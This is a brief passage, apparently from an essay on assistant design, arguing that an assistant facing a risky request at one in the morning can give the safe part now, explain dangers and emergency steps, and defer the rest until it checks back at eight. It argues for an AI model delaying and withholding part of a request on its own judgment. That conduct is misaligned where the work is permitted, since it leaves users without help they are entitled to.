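As the table shows, giving the safe part immediately and the rest later burdens users no more than either measure alone, and usually less. The assistant could also say how long the wait will last and why, give an emergency number, and continue with any other work. In the case of the two brothers, it could tell the chemist, the novelist and the furious man all the same things at one in the morning, including what the dangers are, what to do if someone is hurt, and that it will ask at eight whether they still want the rest.
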